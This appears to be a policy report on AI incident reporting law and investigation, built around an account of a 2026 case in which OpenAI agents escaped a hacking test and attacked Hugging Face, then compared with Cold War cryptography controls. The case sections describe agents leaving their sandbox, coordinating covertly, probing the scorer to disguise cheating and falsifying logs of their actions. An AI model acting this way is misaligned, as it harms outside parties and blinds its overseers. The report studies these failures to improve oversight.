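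The bill goes furthest on outside evaluators. Every "very large" developer, a category that *Congress moves at tech pace* puts at roughly five companies, would have to retain an *independent verification organization* licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. Several provisions would give these evaluators more independence than they have now:

- The developer must give them unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. It may impose confidentiality rules only if it tailors them narrowly to protect business secrets.
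- They must describe any material limit on their access in their report.
- They send each report to the government and the developer simultaneously, so the developer cannot edit it first.
- After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary may order an extra assessment.
- Nobody can sue them over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

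Outside researchers would see less. A developer would have to publish a redacted copy of each regular assessment within 30 days, but the bill does not clearly extend that duty to an assessment ordered after an incident. Developers could also redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms", but after an escape, other developers need to read about the mechanism that failed. The Under Secretary could overrule an excessive redaction, though only if an official asked for a review.

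Incident reports would be even more restricted. Only government staff with "a specific need to know", a phrase familiar from the classification rules, could read them. State attorneys general could request copies. Congress and the president would get anonymized totals once a year, starting in 2028.

The bill would also override the incident-reporting rules in the three state laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Another federal proposal, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) from June, would also have developers report to the Commerce Secretary. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17.

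### What an investigator would need

Air crash investigators can examine wreckage and flight data. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan describe the equivalent evidence for AI. They divide the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors arise from how the developer trained and built the agent. Contextual factors include the task, tools and information the agent received. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observed, understood or decided. Testing these explanations requires activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools. Public incident databases usually lack this evidence because companies contribute voluntarily and leave out sensitive records such as the model's written reasoning.

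Logs may not be enough to explain an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Although the company had the logs, the model and the training data, it could say only that several changes "may have played a part" in combination.

METR published a more demanding proposal on July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes it. Companies would log every incident in which an agent acted against its users' or developers' intentions. Independent researchers would lead, or at least thoroughly review, the investigation of the most serious ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents of this kind at the major developers.

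The investigators would first establish what the agent did, which safeguards were active, whether it tried to deceive anyone and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in its training and judge whether the developer's planned repair would remove it. To do this they would need to:

- run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour;
- read complete transcripts and interview staff;
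- search the training data for similar incidents;
- ideally, retrain a model without parts of the data and see whether the behaviour disappears.

A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts sooner. The access it wants goes well beyond what an incident report would provide, and investigators could get it only through a developer's cooperation or an enforceable law. A security agency could demand the same access, but much of the work METR lists requires experience with training models.

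### Reporting without a penalty waiver

The AI proposals copy aviation's reporting more than its protections. A coalition of more than 120 organizations has proposed SAFE, a set of reporting rules for AI agents. A company would warn an affected organization immediately, file a confidential report within four business days and publish preliminary findings within 30. But under SAFE, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so records a company preserved for everyone's benefit could become evidence against it. The technology company TinyFish points out that SAFE provides no immunity and no independent body to hold the data, and predicts that these gaps will affect how companies behave.

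The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem. Its reporting rules don't waive penalties, and any state attorney general could get a company's reports by asking for them. A general counsel who read those rules would probably tell the engineers to write as little as the law allowed.

Supporters can reply that Congress could protect reports without freeing companies from liability. It could copy the NTSB rule, which keeps an investigator's conclusions out of court but leaves the facts available, so a victim such as Hugging Face could still sue. It could also copy the exclusions for deliberate violations and repeat offenders. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymize some reports, so that the law does not punish those that look hardest for problems.

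Anonymity would work poorly for frontier AI companies. NASA can conceal one pilot's identity among hundreds of thousands, but if an unusually capable unreleased model escapes and only five companies could have built it, competitors will guess which one did. A legal bar on using the report would therefore matter more than removing the company's name.

The individual engineer needs a different kind of protection. The government can reassure a pilot who fears losing her licence by promising not to take it. An engineer at an AI company fears losing her job, which a regulator's waiver would not prevent. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act had strong whistleblower provisions and that the introduced bill has none. Any employee could use the bill's confidential channel, but nothing in the bill would stop her employer from firing her.

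### Investigators who need permission

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation as OpenAI had limited the Hugging Face inquiry, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley also complained that the company had not given the outside investigators more, and he demanded internal communications by October 1. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. A senator's letter is not a subpoena, so the company could decide how fully to answer.

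This voluntary inquiry produced findings no law would have required, including the evidence of concealment. But a company can agree to an inquiry when it expects to look responsible and refuse when it expects to look reckless, so under a voluntary system the public would learn most about the least damaging failures.

The FRONTIER Act would partly solve this. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the Act would create an office to receive reports but give it no investigators and no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents. That objection is fair for smaller developers but too harsh for the largest companies, whose evaluators would have a legal right to records. For those companies, the Under Secretary could also order an assessment and read the supporting material. However, they would still choose and pay their own evaluators, whereas airlines do not choose or pay the people who investigate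 their crashes.

### Weak enforcement

A duty to report also needs a definition of a reportable incident that officials can enforce. In comments on another federal proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022. Four years later, the government still had not settled which incidents companies had to report. Defining "loss of control" could take as long. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency narrow power to write and revise the definition, but the agency under the 2022 law had that power too.

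The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a company that failed to report an incident for a year could owe $365 million. But someone would first have to discover the failure. The Under Secretary would start with no appropriated money, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, and the Commerce Secretary could dismiss her at will. An office like that might treat a powerful company gently, or might not survive a change of administration. Congress could fund the office and give the Under Secretary a fixed term, as it has done for members of the NTSB.

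## What outside investigators added after the containment failures of 2026

Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that the company never meant to release, took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Many copies, working as agents, left their environment during a test of their hacking skill. Between July 11 and 13, they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, read some internal data and copied four private code repositories. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking someone without authorization.

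Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers all published accounts of this containment failure, making it the best documented so far. It is therefore a good case for examining how much outsiders contributed to what was learned about safety.

### Who knew what, and when

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission | That team |
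| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert; responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test | A few OpenAI responders |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service, blocked the routes they had used, told the software's maker about the flaw and resumed testing | OpenAI's responders; the maker knew about the flaw |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems | The public, though not whose agent it was |
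| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public, with a preliminary explanation |
| July 29 | Hugging Face published its technical account; researchers from METR and Redwood Research started work at OpenAI | The public had Hugging Face's side; three outsiders began to see OpenAI's records |
| August 5 | OpenAI staff spoke at Black Hat, a security conference | The public learned that agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May |
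| August 26 | OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood a 91-page one | Anyone who read them |

OpenAI had three chances to recognize the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. In its report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also states that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other, although another team had seen such messages in May. That team's knowledge had not reached those leaders, even though no secrecy rule kept the two groups apart.

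Hugging Face was the first outsider to contribute. It detected and stopped the intrusion and told the public about it before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI might have worked this out alone, since its search had begun with its own alert on July 19. But Hugging Face could confirm the match within a day because it had already done its own forensic work.

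### What the two August reports established

The company's report covers a much longer period. It is the main source for the warnings in May and June, and for another intrusion on July 19, when agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's research systems. Agents running a different internal model took part in the July 19 intrusion, so the problem was not confined to a single model.

It is also the only account of how training contributed. OpenAI searched the records of earlier training runs and found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for breaking into things they were not supposed to touch. Both habits grew during training. Task difficulty also mattered. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in the hacking test, and some of them may be impossible. These unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents with more time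 to reason were also more likely to join the discussion.

OpenAI then tested a remedy by giving models the instructions and software setup that its customers use. This could reduce their tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI called some of these experiments preliminary, and nobody outside the company has reported checking them, though other developers would like to know whether the result holds up.

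The 91-page report by METR and Redwood covers a much shorter period in much more depth. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. People had previously assumed that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Of 533 agents already talking to each other when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. A few limited what they did for ethical reasons, and one declined to take part. The investigators searched every transcript they had for agents that thought of alerting a human and found at most six, none of which did so.

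The two reports give different reasons for the agents' attack. OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that its models had broken in to get the test's solutions, and its August report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers, and that most of them were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. A developer who accepted OpenAI's explanation might hide its answer keys better, while one who accepted the outsiders' explanation would worry more about models that try to deceive whatever is checking them.

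The evidence on motive is only suggestive. An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, with the scorer as the main motive for about 60. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

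The reports also appear to differ on whether agents tampered with the logs. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR and Redwood read transcripts OpenAI had supplied and found at least 96, about 7%, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. These falsifications were small, obvious tests, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in rewriting older entries. OpenAI's monitors may read a different log, or OpenAI may have meant only that no agent had rewritten older entries. Neither report resolves the discrepancy, and a reader who had only OpenAI's would not know it existed. It matters because anyone who plans to investigate an AI incident from logs needs to know whether the AI can alter them.

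Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI had left out the prompt it gave the agents. The outside investigators METR and Redwood did not print the prompt either, but they described it. The instructions allowed only one specified way of attacking each target and warned that any other would fail, which makes it hard to argue that the agents had misunderstood their task.

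OpenAI deserves credit for some of what the outside investigators published. It had described the message board at Black Hat three weeks earlier, and it chose to hand over the records. The investigators' 91 pages added information about scale, motive and the problem with the logs, but almost nothing about why OpenAI failed to act in May and June.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. The appendix to their report shows how much their view changed after those two days.

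The outside investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI selected. They asked for more, received about 200, and wrote in a draft that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know what was missing. OpenAI invited them back on August 5. This time they took a random sample of the agents' messages and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated this with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

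So OpenAI assembled a much fuller set of transcripts, and the team returned on August 15 for two more days. The new transcripts raised coverage to a little over 90%. The investigators learned only then that agents had successfully falsified some of their records. They also found that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent that had handed out much of the work.

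If OpenAI had kept to two days, the public report would have rested on less than a third of the evidence and would have missed the tampering. This is the clearest sign in the case that outside questions improved the investigation. OpenAI was still investigating and might have found the gap later, but it did so in August because three visitors had measured it.

The terms limited the work in other ways:

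- Scope: OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything the team read came from the last week of it. The events of May and July 19 were off limits. So were OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned repairs and the question of how training had produced the behaviour.
- Questions: the two sides agreed on seven. OpenAI asked for one of them, whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.
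- Redaction: OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public, though the team could describe the terms of its visit. A private version of the report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version.
- Money: METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.
- Experiments: the team could not run the internal model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

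The restriction on scope did the most harm. Other developers can learn from those 91 pages how a large group of agents behaves once it has gone wrong, but they have to rely on the company that made the mistake to learn why experienced staff saw the signs and let the test continue. Outsiders carried out the inquiry, but it was not independent in the usual sense, which requires that the party that had the incident control neither the scope nor the published findings. METR asked for much more in its wider proposal for such investigations, published the day before the visit began.

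Reading the logs caused a different problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the team used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them. It made mistakes that nobody caught for some time, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. METR could not rule out that the model had lied. Government investigators would probably also have needed an AI system to read the logs, though they might have chosen one from another company.

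The team also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It admitted that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. Investigators with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### Anthropic's search and the British institute's test

The quickest safety lessons of the summer came before any outside investigator had started work. Two days after OpenAI's announcement of July 21, Anthropic began to search its own hacking tests for similar escapes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models reached the internet and broke into the systems of real organizations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of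 the three organizations before it published on July 30, and neither had noticed anything.

OpenAI's first announcement was short, contained no logs, and gave a motive that METR and Redwood later disputed, but it still prompted another company to investigate. That is strong evidence for publishing basic facts early, though it involves only one company, which has a large safety staff.

METR's involvement helped Anthropic before METR had investigated anything. In August, while gathering transcripts to send to METR, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

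In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, because a misconfiguration had left internet access on and Claude had written that it believed it was in a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on September 9, withdrew much of that diagnosis. Researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its transcript, adding stronger hints that the targets were real. The model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

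No outsider forced that correction, so a company can evidently find its own errors, at least when it expects someone else to read the same transcripts. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript so that other researchers could build on the analysis.

By September, Anthropic had built a set of tests from the year's incidents, including one inspired by part of the attack on Hugging Face. Mythos 5 was the most likely of the models tested to attack outside parties or leave its sandbox. In the test that recreated one of Anthropic's own incidents, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic was unsure how well these results would carry over to real situations. Even so, it had relied on published details to go from another company's failure to its own measurements in about seven weeks.

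Anthropic's agreement with METR was more generous than OpenAI's. It ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could tell it confidential information. But access does not guarantee publication, as two of METR's other projects at Anthropic show. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review, though it removed nothing. In November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Neither project concerned an incident, but similar terms for an incident report could prevent outside readers from checking its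 conclusions, even if the investigators were well informed.

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported a failure in its own testing. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 test runs. This time the internet access was deliberate. The institute had switched it on, as it normally did for hacking tests, and has since stopped doing so. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model wrote to a volunteer maintainer of one of the targeted projects, "I don't think your warning is fair".

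The institute has a security mandate and works closely with British intelligence agencies, yet it disclosed this embarrassing incident itself and followed up with a longer investigation on October 23. Anthropic released *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) the same day. Neither party was neutral, since Anthropic had trained the model and the institute had connected it to the internet. But each had an interest in examining the other's part, and readers could compare the two accounts.

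### The July case under three arrangements

The record shows how the July incident went when the company decided what to disclose. It contains no evidence of how the incident would have gone under other rules, so any answer to that question depends on assumptions.

Suppose that under *protected civilian investigation* the law gave OpenAI 72 hours to report a serious loss of control, barred using its report as grounds for punishment, and let independent investigators demand records and publish findings. Suppose that under *classification* OpenAI had the same deadline but reported to a security agency, which classified its analysis, and that a contract barred OpenAI from publishing. Hugging Face had signed nothing and could speak freely. The table shows who would probably have learned something new at each date.

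| Date | Company discretion (what happened) | Protected civilian investigation | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A few OpenAI responders | The same few, unless one of them filed a protected report about a near miss | The same few, unless OpenAI chose to call the agency |
| July 5–8 | OpenAI's responders, and the software's maker | Also the investigators, by July 8 | Also the agency, by July 8 |
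| July 16 | The public, from Hugging Face | The public; investigators might connect the attack with OpenAI's report | The public; the agency might make the same connection and ask Hugging Face to say no more |
| July 21 | The public, from OpenAI | The public, from OpenAI or the investigators | Hugging Face and the agency; other developers only if the agency warned them |
| July 29 | Three invited researchers, about one week of activity | Investigators, about everything from May onward | Investigators with clearances, about everything from May onward |
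| August 5 | The public, from the Black Hat talk | Perhaps nobody, if investigators asked OpenAI to wait | Nobody |
| August 26 | The public, from two detailed reports | The public, from a preliminary statement; a full report months later | People with a clearance and a need to know; perhaps a short public summary |

A 72-hour reporting deadline could have helped most early in the incident. OpenAI discovered on July 5 that agents had taken over an internal service, so the deadline would have expired on July 8, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Someone outside the company might then have asked why it had resumed testing, or the report might have sat unread for those three days. A security agency and a civilian body would have had the same opportunity to ask, so the benefit would come from prompt reporting and enough staff to read the report, not from secrecy.

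The arrangements begin to differ on July 21. A classified warning could have prompted Anthropic to search its records if the agency had thought to warn Anthropic and Anthropic had staff cleared to receive the warning. But Irregular, the contractor that built the environment where Anthropic's incidents happened, would have needed the warning too, as would every university and small company that runs hacking tests. Unlike a classified warning, a public announcement also reaches organizations the agency doesn't know about.

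Classification would improve on company discretion in one respect, because the agency's investigators could have examined the warnings in May, OpenAI's decisions in June and the repairs, all of which OpenAI kept from METR and Redwood. If the agency had then ordered every large developer to make changes, as Ortega's regime would allow, practice might have improved more than it did. But outside researchers could not have checked whether the agency had identified the right cause. There is a real risk that it would have been wrong, since OpenAI, METR and Redwood read many of the same transcripts and OpenAI still disagrees with the other two about the agents' motive.

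The civilian arrangement would have been slower in August. Full investigations take weeks or months, and investigators often want companies to stay quiet in the meantime. On August 26, readers would probably have known less than they actually did, and they would have had to wait for a report that covered the whole story.

This comparison may make company discretion look better than it deserves. OpenAI went public five days after Hugging Face, which by then had evidence pointing to OpenAI. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, as two of the organizations in Anthropic's cases did, OpenAI could have told it privately and published nothing. Anthropic published incidents that the victims had not noticed, so companies sometimes disclose without that kind of pressure. But it did so nine days after OpenAI's announcement, when every AI company could expect questions about its own tests.

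## What controls on cryptography did to research and to security

Nobody can rerun the July attack under different secrecy rules, but earlier controls on cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, offer a comparison. Between 1975 and 2000, the US government tried to slow the spread of cryptography research through export law, secrecy orders, research grants and polite requests. The NSA expected open research to harm national security, while academics expected secrecy to leave ordinary computers unprotected. Enough time has passed to compare both predictions with what happened.

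### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in code first had to share a secret key, often by courier. In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way to avoid this in *New Directions in Cryptography*. In *public-key cryptography*, each person publishes one key and keeps a linked key private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can read it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised a practical version called RSA, which relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers.

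Three employees of GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, had already invented public-key cryptography. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible. Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973, and a year later Malcolm Williamson found the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman would publish. GCHQ saw no practical use for the work and kept it secret until December 1997.

Secrecy clearly withheld knowledge here, but the loss was smaller than it may seem. Outsiders repeated each discovery within two to six years, and the computers of 1973 would have run the method very slowly. The bigger difference was that outsiders did more with the idea. Diffie and Hellman saw that a private key could also sign documents, which the British seem to have missed, and many other researchers then tested and improved the methods. The NSA itself eventually used RSA to exchange keys in secure government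 telephones.

The NSA was dismayed at the time, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), whose article in Stanford's alumni magazine draws on interviews and a declassified NSA history. According to that history, the agency regarded the Diffie-Hellman technique as classified, although it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not used classified material. The agency also missed a chance to stop RSA when its staff reviewed the application for the grant that funded Rivest's work. They approved it because the wording was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". A more alert reviewer might have delayed RSA for years without anyone outside the government knowing what had been lost.

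### Export rules and secrecy orders

Cryptography was on the Munitions List, and the export rules also covered "technical data". That could include a paper presented at an open scientific meeting where foreigners might be present, according to the congressional study *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1987).

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a conference with several papers on cryptography. He warned that the institute and the authors could be prosecuted. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's new director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that Inman cited a Senate committee's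 finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

The letter had an effect even if nobody at the NSA had ordered it. Hellman had already asked the agency which subjects to avoid, and its staff had refused to tell him. Stanford's lawyer thought that publishing was legal and promised to defend him, but warned that Hellman would have to serve any jail sentence himself. In October Hellman presented the work of two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, because a long court case would have been harder on a student. Both stood on the stage while he spoke. The government did not prosecute anyone.

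Secrecy orders were a blunter control. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the patent office issued a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act, without giving a reason or an end date. Davida could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he described the invention to anyone except federal agents. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted both orders by October 1978.

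The NSA's own researchers and its specialists in protecting communications opposed a secrecy order on the scrambler, according to an agency account quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). One official pointed out that many similar systems were already public. But the operations staff wanted the order, and Inman decided to "err on the side of national security". Judge Warren reasoned in much the same way in the *Progressive* case a year later. Inman's choice backfired, because the dispute over the two orders put the agency on the defensive. He later told Congress that the NSA had sponsored 260 secrecy orders and had cancelled 62 of them in a single year.

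### Inman's appeal and the voluntary review

Inman's lawyers first drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict cryptographic information for up to five years, but Congress and the Carter administration wanted less Pentagon control over research. In January 1979, Inman appealed directly to researchers in the first public speech by an NSA director. The agency feared that foreign governments would read the new research, realize their codes were weak and replace them. It also feared that academics would unknowingly publish principles on which American codes relied. Inman wanted to negotiate, but he did not rule out restrictions.

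The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a nine-member group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary system instead:

1. An author sends a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal, so the security review need not delay publication.
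2. The NSA replies promptly and explains any changes it wants, as far as it can.
3. An author who disagrees may appeal to five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. The author may still publish, whatever the answer.

Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

The NSA's review stopped very few papers. By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the researchers. By 1984 researchers had submitted about 200, and the agency had challenged nine. They changed six of those and withdrew three, or 1.5% of all submissions. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research. Other controls of the period were much harsher. In 1982 the Defense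 Department forced the withdrawal of about 100 unclassified papers from a single meeting of optical engineers.

These figures are good evidence that a security agency can review research without stifling it. However, the 1984 count came from the NSA, and the figures leave out people who never submitted a paper, changed their subject or stayed out of the field, as well as research that never got funding. In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation that publishing the results of proposals by Rivest and Adleman would seriously harm national security, and offered to discuss providing the funding itself. Adleman feared that his work would end up classified. The foundation eventually funded both projects, but it told Adleman to hold back any potentially classifiable result for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to the same condition for Rivest's grant, which he got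 only in September 1981, after MIT and the foundation agreed on different wording.

The arrangement was also not entirely voluntary. Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, twice told scientists that the government might impose restraint if they did not restrain themselves, according to The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982). Companies had further reasons to comply. In 1989 Merkle, now at Xerox, wrote a paper on fast, cheap encryption. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports Xerox officials as saying that the NSA had asked them not to publish it. The agency said that it had no record of reviewing the paper and that it approved about 93% of those it saw.

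Xerox held the paper back and called this a business decision. John Gilmore, a computer consultant, had heard that the company was worried about its dealings with the agency. One of Merkle's reviewers gave him a copy, and he sent it to more than 8,000 sites around the world. The incident showed that a single reader who disagreed with the review could make it ineffective. Decades later, Inman recalled that the system "fell apart" after about ten years because cryptography had acquired so many uses, but in 1996 the National Research Council described it as still in effect.

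### A stronger cipher with a shorter key

The best argument for secrecy comes from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the government adopted in 1977. Banks relied on it for decades. The NSA had secretly advised on the design, and critics suspected the agency of hiding a weakness in it.

In 1990 the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called *differential cryptanalysis*. The attacker has the cipher encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then gradually works out the key from how the encrypted versions differ. The attack worked well against several ciphers but poorly against DES. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explained that IBM's team had built in safeguards against it from the start, and that it needed more than 10<sup>15</sup> bytes of messages chosen by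 the attacker. The National Research Council adds that some of the changes the NSA suggested appear to have strengthened DES against the attack.

For about 13 years, DES users had protection against an attack that almost nobody knew about. If IBM and the NSA had explained the design, they would have revealed the attack. But their secret protected only DES users, and designers who had never heard of the attack went on building ciphers that it could break, including FEAL, which the Japanese telephone company NTT introduced in 1987.

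The NSA also weakened DES by shortening its key. Each bit removed from a key halves the number of keys an attacker must try. According to the declassified history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Inman now says the aim was a cipher that would keep out business competitors but not a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

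For years the agency denied having done this. In 1979 Inman called the allegation that it had tampered with DES "totally false". In written answers that Abernathy (1992) published in *The NSA Papers*, the NSA again denied imposing or attempting to impose any weakness. Outsiders could see that the key was short, but they could not tell that the agency's other advice was good. Some spent years looking for a trap in the part of the cipher that the designers had strengthened.

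### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed a chip called Clipper for encrypting telephone calls. Clipper used a strong, classified cipher called Skipjack, but the government would hold a copy of each chip's key so that police with legal authority could listen. Nearly all the written comments opposed the plan, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994.

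Officials had let five outside cryptographers study Skipjack in secret, and the five found no significant risk that anyone would break it by a shortcut. Their 1993 report covered only the cipher. Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories examined the rest of the system in 1994, after getting hold of a test device. Each encrypted call carried a block of data that identified the key police would need to request, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from tampering with it. Because a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, Blaze could feed the device random blocks until it accepted one, which took less than an hour on average. The caller would then have strong encryption that police could not undo. Blaze published the result as *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*.

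The NSA replied that there were easier ways to avoid wiretaps. That was true, and the flaw exposed nobody's calls, but it defeated the feature the government had created Clipper to provide. When the government declassified Skipjack in 1998, outsiders quickly broke slightly simplified versions but not the full cipher, so the five reviewers had been right about the part they examined. OpenAI's visitors in August 2026 faced a similar limit. They could study what the agents did but not the safeguards that failed to stop them.

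### Export-grade encryption

While officials argued about Clipper, software companies could generally export encryption easily only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Keys that short made it 65,536 times easier to break by trial and error than DES. For public-key methods such as RSA, the usual limit was 512 bits, also far below what experts recommended.

The NSA had a reasonable defence of the system. In its 1992 answers, it said it approved more than 90% of the encryption exports referred to it and knew of no American company that export rules had stopped from using strong encryption itself. But the approved exports included products that companies had weakened to get a licence. Davida complained in 1989 that the United States led the world in cryptographic research but had no products.

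American browsers and servers had to communicate with foreign ones, so programmers built both strong and "export-grade" encryption into the same software, and many left the weak option in place after the rules changed. In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK, in which someone who controls the connection tricks a browser and a website into using export-grade RSA. By then, anyone could break its 512-bit keys in a few hours on rented computers for about $100. More than a third of the encrypted websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable, and so was the NSA's public site. Two months later another team published Logjam, a similar attack on the Diffie-Hellman key exchange that affected about 8% of the million most popular websites.

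Programmers share the blame, since they had 15 years to delete the old code. But the weakness existed because officials had asked for it so that the NSA could keep reading foreigners' messages. It also endangered Americans, long after those officials wrote the rule.

### How the controls ended

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The department said he did. He sued in 1995, and the case depended on whether computer code is speech. The government argued that code is more like a machine, because anyone can load it into a computer and encrypt messages. Bernstein replied that programmers read code to understand ideas, as mathematicians read equations. The rules were hard to defend on either view, because the State Department let people export the book *Applied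 Cryptography*, with its printed code, but refused a licence for a disk containing the same code.

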